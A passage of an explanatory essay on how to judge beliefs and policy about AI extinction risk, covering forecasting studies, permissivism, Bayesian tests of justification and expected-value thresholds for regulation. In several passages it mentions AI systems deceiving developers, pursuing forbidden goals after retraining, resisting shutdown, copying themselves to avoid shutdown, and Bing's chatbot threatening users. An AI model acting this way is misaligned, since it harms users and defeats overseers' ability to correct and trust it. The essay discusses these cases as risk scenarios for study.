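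The study supports part of the parity claim, because neither group could show that the other was wrong, and an outsider has no easy way to choose between them. But it doesn't follow that a person who has never thought about AI is in as good a position as the participants. They could explain most of the opposing case and say what would change their minds and by how much. Their most extreme forecasts also moderated. The lowest among the sceptics rose from one in a billion to one in a million, and the highest among the worried participants fell from 65% to 55%.

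### Can the same evidence justify different credences?

Perhaps both groups were justified. *Permissivism* is the view that one body of evidence can justify more than one credence in the same claim. The opposite view, *uniqueness*, is that a body of evidence justifies at most one.

The philosopher Richard Feldman defends uniqueness with the example of a detective who has strong evidence against one suspect and equally strong evidence against another, and knows that only one of them did it. She should suspend judgment. If two detectives share this evidence and have discussed it fully, Feldman doesn't think one can reasonably accuse the first suspect while the other reasonably accuses the second.

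Another philosopher, Roger White, argues that permissivism makes a person's belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence about AI permits credences of both 0.12% and 20%, and a sceptic knows this. She could have skipped her 80 hours of work and taken a pill that gave her one of the two credences at random. Either way she would have ended up with a credence that the evidence permits, but nobody would think the pill was a good way to find out about AI.

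Miriam Schoenfield, who defends permissivism, replies that people have different standards for weighing evidence. For example, one person gives more weight to theoretical arguments and another to historical records. The sceptic thinks her own standards are more likely to lead to the truth, so she has a reason to use them and to refuse the pill. She can still accept that someone with different standards could rationally reach 20%.

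This answers the charge that the sceptic's belief is arbitrary from her own point of view. It is less satisfying to an outsider, who wants to know why she should trust her standards if rational people can trust the opposite ones. On many subjects she could point to her results, but on extinction from AI she can only point to how well the same standards worked elsewhere.

Suppose two perfectly rational people start with the same prior, and each knows the other's current credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on. Robert Aumann proved that their credences must then be identical. This holds even if they have seen different evidence, because each person's credence reveals something about the evidence behind it. But *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* warns that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice. In the AI study, much of the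 disagreement seems to have been about priors.

Neither view supports the parity claim, so we don't have to settle this debate to assess it. If uniqueness is true, people with the same evidence and different credences can't all be justified. If permissivism is true, some of them can be, but only within limits. For example, two careful examiners might give the same history essay 62 and 68 without either making a mistake. But an examiner who gives it 9 has made a mistake, and so has one who gives it 65 without reading it.

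The claim that everyone's beliefs are equally justified requires a much more extreme view, that the evidence permits *every* credence. People who think credences only have to be consistent with each other come close to accepting this. They can't criticise someone who starts out 99% sure that AI will turn everyone into teapots, as long as his other credences fit. Even on their view, he has to revise that credence when new evidence comes in, by the amount his own likelihood ratios require.

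People also have different evidence, so they can have different credences without anyone having reasoned badly. A retired teacher who has read one good article might be justified in a credence of 5%, even if a researcher who knows much more should be at 1% or 30%.

### Explaining the other side away

Each side also has explanations for the other's beliefs that have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. If only one side's beliefs came from bias, we would have a good reason to prefer the other side's.

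Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that self-selection biases forecasts of catastrophe. People who worry about catastrophes may be more likely to take up forecasting, since many forecasters belong to communities that share those worries. But the superforecasters' estimate is already low, so either this bias is weak or the estimate would have been lower without it. Selection more plausibly explains why AI safety researchers are worried, but it also affects who builds AI. Someone who becomes convinced that powerful AI will kill everyone is less likely to take a job making AI more powerful, so the people who do that job will tend to be less worried than average.

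Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. In a footnote, they say they find those reasons less persuasive, and that people who want restrictive policies should have to defend their high estimates. That requirement may be fair in a policy debate, but listing reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk doesn't show that they do.

They also suspect *group identity*, because they think stating a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. The 2023 study found something similar on both sides. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could be conformity, but it could also be sensible, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second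 explanation is more likely. Researchers could test this by asking participants whether they would still follow their peers after seeing that the peers' new reasons were bad.

Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are wishful, and that rich technology executives may think their fortunes and bunkers protect them more than they do. Wishful thinking seems to explain dismissal of AI risk better than alarm about it, since hardly anyone wants to die. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they may be the most important people in history. He thought superforecasters had much less at stake, and would have lost little by raising their risk estimates from 0.1% to 2 or 3%. The groups do differ in this way, although a forecaster with a reputation for caution might be reluctant to say publicly that a stranger had persuaded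 him to fear a catastrophe.

*Money* is even harder to use in judging a speaker's estimate. A company could play down the dangers of its products to avoid regulation, or exaggerate them to make the products sound powerful. Véliz suspects that some warnings are partly marketing. Because a financial interest could explain either statement, learning that a speaker has one doesn't tell us whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

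People who fear AI often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments, and there is some evidence for this. In a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the central ideas in the case for alarm. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being shut down. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

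This doesn't show that the worried experts are right. People who can explain what it means to have Saturn in the seventh house are more likely to believe in astrology, because those who think it is nonsense don't bother to learn the vocabulary. Experts who think talk of AI catastrophe is silly may likewise have skipped the reading. The 2023 study is a better test, because its sceptics did the reading. Some of them listed instrumental convergence among the best arguments against their own view, and the sceptics' median estimate was still 0.12% at the end.

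The survey is better evidence about whether experts' beliefs are justified than about whether they are true. An expert who dismisses the danger without having heard of one of the main arguments for it has not answered that argument, even if a good answer exists. But most of the experts surveyed did not dismiss the danger, since 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

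### When a cause undermines a belief

Every belief has a cause, so finding a belief's cause isn't enough to discredit it. Suppose a mother believes that her son is the best violinist in his school. She would believe this whether or not it was true, so her belief is no evidence about his playing. In terms of Bayes' theorem, its likelihood ratio is 1. If she learns this about herself and has no other grounds, she should give up the belief. That doesn't mean he plays badly, so she should think what she would about any other pupil. If judges who listened from behind a screen also ranked him first, she can keep her belief, because it no longer depends on her being his mother.

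A researcher who came to fear AI because all his friends did is in a similar position. If he has nothing else to go on, he should give up his credence when he learns this. If he has since studied the arguments and can defend them, their quality doesn't depend on how he found them. He should still check them with extra care, because the same friendships may affect which arguments seem good to him. A listener should give his opinion less weight than a neutral person's, but she can judge his arguments for herself.

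Sometimes a belief depends on an accident that isn't an obvious bias. Suppose a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% realises that if she had studied economics, she would have said 1%. Schoenfield thinks her response should depend on whether the evidence permits both estimates. If it does, the discovery doesn't show that she has made a mistake. If it permits only one, at least one of the estimates is wrong, and she can't just assume it's the 1%.

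### Judging a belief before the outcome

We can judge a belief about AI without knowing how AI will turn out by asking five questions:

- Do the person's credences fit together?
- Has she considered the evidence that she could easily find, including evidence against her view?
- Can she answer the best-known objections?
- Can she say what would change her mind?
- Is she only as confident as her reasons allow?

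The first question can show, before the outcome is known, that a belief is worse than an alternative *whatever happens*. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 60% chance that it won't. If it does, her Brier scores for the two claims (lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If it doesn't, the two scores swap and the total is the same. Had she given each claim 50%, her total would have been 0.5 in either case.

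The second and third questions follow from the violinist example. Someone who looks only at evidence for her view would hold it however strong the evidence against it was. An objection can defeat her argument even if she hasn't heard it, so unless she has looked for objections, she can't tell whether her argument supports her view.

The fourth question is harder to answer than it sounds, because her present credence has to be the average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose her credence is 10%, and a serious case of an AI deceiving its developers before 2030 would raise it to 15%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of such a case, then reaching 2030 without one must lower her credence to 5%. Many people can name news that would make them more confident but none that would make them less confident.

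The fifth question is about the size of the claim, since near-certainty needs much stronger support than "it might well happen".

Someone can pass all five tests and still be wrong, or fail them all and be right, as with any standard of justification. But similar habits make people more accurate on questions whose answers can be checked. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people forecast political events better after training in how to combine different kinds of information and avoid common biases. Nobody can prove that such habits also improve forecasts about extinction. Still, anyone who thinks everyone's beliefs are equally justified would have to explain why ignoring evidence makes people less accurate about elections but doesn't matter on a harder question.

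These tests don't favour experts either, because anyone can pass the fifth by claiming less. A bus driver who thinks AI probably won't kill everyone, but wouldn't be amazed to learn that the danger is serious, needs far less evidence than a professor who is 99% sure that it will or that it won't.

### Four believers

Victor is 97% sure that AI will kill everyone by 2100. He has read the main books and their critics, and can explain the sceptics' case better than most sceptics can. Asked what would change his mind, he says that if researchers catch a model deceiving them, it will confirm his view, and if they don't, the model is probably hiding it. But if honest-looking behaviour is just as likely whether or not he is right, then so is deception, and neither should change his credence. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that researchers will catch a model deceiving them by 2030, and that this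 would raise his credence to 98%, then it would have to fall to 88% if they don't. He is also more confident than his argument allows, since he needs to be at least 97% sure that someone will build a deadly AI, and at least 97% sure that nothing will stop it. Victor could fix this by lowering his credence, without giving up any of his arguments.

Nadia builds language models and knows more than Victor about how current systems work and fail. She puts the chance of extinction at one in a million because she thinks a program that predicts words can't want anything. Timothy Gowers once made much the same objection to Yudkowsky, and she hasn't heard the usual reply to it. She also tells investors that her company's models will soon run whole businesses, and tells reporters that they will always need a person to press the button. She may be able to reconcile these claims, but so far she hasn't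 tried. The sceptics in the 2023 study had better reasons than hers, such as the number of steps involved and the difficulty of killing people in remote places, yet their median estimate was about a thousand times higher.

Ruth has read a book from each side and has a credence between 0.5% and 30%. She can't narrow it down, and says so. Several years of powerful AI agents doing important work with no sign of hidden goals would lower both ends of her range, and a model that kept pursuing a forbidden goal after its developers had tried to train it away would raise them. She does well on all five questions. Her uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough, since someone who has never looked at the evidence and says nobody can know is just as uncertain. She also rejects the parity claim. She thinks Victor's 97% and Nadia's one in a million are both mistakes, and she can explain why.

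Tom tells his friends that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone by 2030. He read this in The Irish Times, which attributed the forecast to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic and joked that humanity's odds of still existing by 2030 are "almost 90 per cent". This is another garbled version of Evan Hubinger's forecast, which was for the next ten years. Most of what anyone knows comes from other people, so there is nothing wrong with believing a newspaper. Tom is well justified in believing that some people who build AI are very frightened of it. He isn't justified in his 10%, because he doesn't know whose estimate it is or what it was based on, and he would probably change his mind just as easily if he read tomorrow that the danger was overblown.

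If someone insisted on a single number from Ruth, she might also say 10%, but she would have reasons for it.

It is less clear how to rank Victor and Nadia. He has considered the objections more carefully, and she has better first-hand evidence about today's systems. Their beliefs are hard to compare, but that doesn't make them equally justified. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement would put one of them ahead. Suppose Nadia reads a good article on instrumental convergence and finds a partial answer to it. Her belief is now somewhat better justified than it was, yet it still isn't clearly better or worse justified than Victor's.

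## Does the standard of evidence change with what is at stake?

Suppose Ruth, whose credence in extinction runs from 0.5% to 30%, becomes the minister in charge of AI policy. She has learned nothing new about AI, but her mistakes could now harm millions of people. Nearly everyone agrees that the higher stakes can change what it is rational for her to do, but philosophers disagree about whether they can also change what she is justified in believing.

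### The bank on Saturday

The philosopher Keith DeRose introduced a well-known example in 1992. On a Friday afternoon, a man and his wife drive to the bank to pay in their wages and find long queues. He suggests coming back the next day, and says he knows the bank will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, the couple have written a large cheque, which will bounce unless they pay in the money before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and asks whether he knows it will be open. He admits that he doesn't, and goes in to check.

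His answer sounds right both times, even though his evidence is the same. DeRose thinks the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others, just as "tall" does when we're talking about basketball players. Jason Stanley used similar cases in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) to argue that whether a person knows something can depend on what she stands to lose. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had made a similar argument about justification in 2002. In their view, you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true. With the cheque about to bounce, the man can't rationally drive home, so he isn't justified in believing that the bank will be open.

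If Fantl and McGrath are right, Ruth the minister needs more evidence than Ruth the private citizen to believe outright that AI won't kill everyone. But the high stakes don't reduce the evidence she needs to believe that it will. If that belief would lead her to ban AI, a mistake would be harmful too, so she would need more evidence for it as well.

Evidentialists reply that the cheque gives the man a reason to look up the opening hours but is not evidence of what they are. They can also object that, on the rival view, the man could become justified in believing that the bank opens on Saturdays just because his brother offered to cover the cheque, although he had learned nothing about the bank.

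The dispute is mostly about outright belief. Both sides can accept that the man's credence should be 95% in both versions and still disagree about whether that is enough for belief. So the stakes are no reason to raise a p(doom) from 1% to 10%, or to lower it. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says that "the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability".

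### Accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid considering the consequences of mistakes. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so before accepting one, a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

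He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an unstoppable chain reaction. Homeland Security Newswire recounts that in 1942 Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others examined whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. They could use physics to work out how unlikely the disaster was, but they also had to judge how much risk was acceptable.

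Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This lets people use the same probability for different decisions. A 99% chance that a batch of vaccine is safe might be enough to test it on animals but far too low to inject a million children. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and objected that a scientist who reports 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that being 99% confident of something doesn't require accepting a further claim about one's confidence.

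The experts on the LEAP panel do roughly what Jeffrey recommends when they give probabilities of catastrophe and leave the decisions to governments. But an AI company has to release a model or hold it back, so at some point it must treat the claim that the model is safe as good enough to act on. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that such a claim needs stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. He cites the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable failure records. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and he coded it alone, but it suggests that the field is far from meeting his standard.

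### When a weak belief is enough

The earlier example of a precaution that cost 1 unit and averted a loss of 100 has a general form. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster without the precaution, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* what the precaution costs. For someone who maximises expected value, it is worth taking if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

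The threshold for *p* is therefore *C* / (*r* × *L*). A larger loss lowers this threshold, which is why *Big Bang, Low Bar* says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 trillion, and Ruth is considering three measures. The figures are invented, but they show how much the threshold can vary. The last two columns use the final medians of the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 study as if they were estimates of this disaster.

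| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth it if *p* is above | Net gain if *p* is 0.12% | Net gain if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents | $0.2 billion | 1% | 0.02% | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Outsiders must test each major model | $20 billion | 10% | 0.2% | −$8 billion | $1,980 billion |
| A long ban on advanced AI | $5,000 billion | 50% | 10% | −$4,940 billion | $5,000 billion |

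At a credence of 0.12%, for example, the reporting rule saves an expected 0.0012 × 0.01 × $100 trillion, or $1.2 billion, and costs $0.2 billion. Someone who thinks the disaster very unlikely can therefore still support the rule. The same credence is far too low to justify the ban.

If Ruth applies her range of 0.5% to 30% to this disaster, the whole range is above the thresholds for reporting and testing, but the threshold for the ban falls within the range.

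No one can decide what to do from a p(doom) without the other numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. In this example, 15% would be enough to justify the ban.

The share *r* matters as much as *p*, though people argue about it less. If the ban would remove only 10% of the risk, it wouldn't be justified if *p* were below 50%. If the ban would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, *r* is negative and no value of *p* could justify the ban on these grounds. The losses from the ban must also include whatever good AI would have done in the meantime.

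### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If a larger loss always lowers the threshold, a large enough loss can seem to justify anything. Nick Bostrom illustrated this in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging", a name Eliezer Yudkowsky had given the problem two years earlier. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until he is claiming magical powers and promising a vast number of extra days of happy life. Pascal then hands over the wallet, because even a tiny chance of so large a reward has a high expected value. For example, if the mugger offers ten quadrillion days and Pascal gives the promise one chance in a quadrillion of being true, the expected gain is ten days.

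Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people, in judging how bad extinction would be, include all the future lives it would prevent. If that is ten quadrillion lives, a measure that cut the risk by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, and reducing extinction risk would take priority over almost everything else. But there is also a tiny chance that slowing AI down would leave humanity unable to stop an asteroid, and that loss would be just as large. Nobody has evidence precise enough to show which of two such tiny probabilities is greater, so the calculation doesn't help us decide whether to slow AI down.

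One proposed way to keep tiny chances of huge losses from dominating a decision is to limit how much any loss can count. Another is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, such as one in 100,000. But a power station might have 10,000 vital parts, each with a one in a million chance of causing a meltdown. An engineer who ignored each of those chances would be ignoring a total risk of about 1%. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

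Narayanan and Kapoor extend the warning to ordinary catastrophes. With billions of lives at risk, they write, even a 1% chance would seem to call for drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. The comparison to Pascal's mugging is much weaker here, because people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than 1%, and nobody thinks they are being exploited. If 1% is a reasonable estimate, a government should take it seriously, but Narayanan and Kapoor's real objection is that nobody can show that it is reasonable.

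### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection, which could apply even if Ruth's credence were justified and her sums were right. They write that a state "should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens with different outlooks should be able to accept the reasons for the most basic laws.

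Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would mainly hurt the people and companies that use these models. If Ruth tells them only that an expert put the risk at 10%, she has given them nothing they can examine. She needs a better reason to close someone else's business than to sell her own shares, which she may do on a hunch.

But this standard, applied strictly, would rule out a lot of ordinary policy. Governments tax people to fund armies based on predictions about foreign powers that reasonable people dispute. The standard also leaves out people whom AI companies put at risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis because they gamble more with other people's lives than with their own. *Is Avoiding Extinction from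 AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) doubts that extinction should dominate the debate, but it also asks whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like AI". A citizen can reasonably reject the belief that such a system would be safe enough to build.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them alone. Many people hold this political view, but it doesn't follow from anything about AI.

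Aryeh Englander, the reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are needless or harmful, accepted that the forecasts are unreliable. But he said uncertainty "cuts both ways", and he wasn't at all sure that restrictions were right either.

His reply is good, but it does not refute the political standard. Narayanan and Kapoor can insist that anyone who wants a restriction must justify it, without themselves predicting its effects.

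### Covering a wide range, or playing safe

For a minister who can't estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. Their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, gives the example of preparing for pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. This would help against both natural outbreaks and those that somebody caused with AI's help, so a government can justify it without a view on the risk of extinction.

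Some other sceptics also favour modest measures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses the idea that AI agents act on motives of their own, but predicts that criminals and governments will use the agents to do harm. It argues that the measures needed are usually less sweeping than either people alarmed about AI or their critics suppose.

Englander accepted this approach but asked whether the policies shouldn't also be good if the risk is high. A measure that removes 1% of a 20% risk leaves 19.8%, even if everyone finds it sensible. In Ruth's example, outside testing does reasonably well across the range, losing $8 billion at 0.12% and gaining almost $2 trillion at 20%. But at 20%, the ban would gain about $3 trillion more. If she chooses testing because it is never a very bad choice, she has to accept that it may not reduce the risk enough.

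The *precautionary principle* gives more weight to the worst case. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes it roughly as a rule against policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. The principle seems to support a ban on powerful AI, but she argues that it can lead to opposite conclusions depending on how many decisions we consider at once.

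Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model adds a 0.01% chance. The principle then permits each release but forbids a series of a thousand, because their total risk is about 9.5%. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to choose whether to apply the principle to each release or to the whole series, and she doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given the slow response to climate change.

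A regulator who considers each AI release alone may ignore its risk because it is small. An engineer who ignores the small risk from each part of a power station makes the same mistake. Comparing the expected cost of each release with its benefit avoids this. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a release with a 0.01% chance of causing one has an expected cost of $10 billion, so its benefit must be at least that large, whether the regulator considers it alone or with the others.

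Precaution can have dangers of its own. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics is the precautionary principle helpful*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suspects that the precautionary principle appeals to people partly because they hate losses more than they enjoy gains, and so notice the harm a technology might do more than the good they would miss. The technologist Ramez Naam fears that tight control of AI would concentrate power and might lead to totalitarianism. But in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he also says he would reconsider if he really believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. So he too needs some view of how likely extinction is, even if it is only that the chance is too small to matter.

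### Should governments wait for better evidence?

If governments act early, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait, people may suffer preventable harm. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting the standard too high can stop the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Effects that are new or hard to measure also leave less evidence than familiar ones, even if they are just as serious. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies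 spent years trying to delay regulation by calling for more research.

That history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence. Casper and colleagues report that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to industry. The history doesn't show that the request is wrong, though, since honest people also ask for evidence when they don't have enough.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning certain uses is substantive. Process rules might require developers to register their largest models, report incidents and have outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these cost less and produce the missing evidence. In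 February 2025 they listed 15 process measures and judged that Britain and the United States had fully adopted only one, a national institute to study AI.

We can put a value on such evidence. Suppose Ruth has a credence of 5%, so she rejects the ban. A testing programme has a one in four chance of raising her credence to 20%, and otherwise lowers it to zero. At 20%, the ban would be worth $5 trillion more than it costs, so the programme is worth a quarter of that, or $1.25 trillion, even though testing itself removes none of the risk. The programme has this value only if the results arrive in time and could change her decision. If the most alarming result would raise her credence only to 8%, she would reject the ban whatever the tests found, so they would be worth nothing for that decision.

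The two sides have since moved closer. By July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of researchers were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers. They also favoured "if-then" plans, in which people agree on a response before the evidence comes in. For instance, Parliament could decide now that companies must stop training larger models if independent testers find that an AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave that kind of finding a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and could support such a law while expecting that the ban would probably never be triggered.
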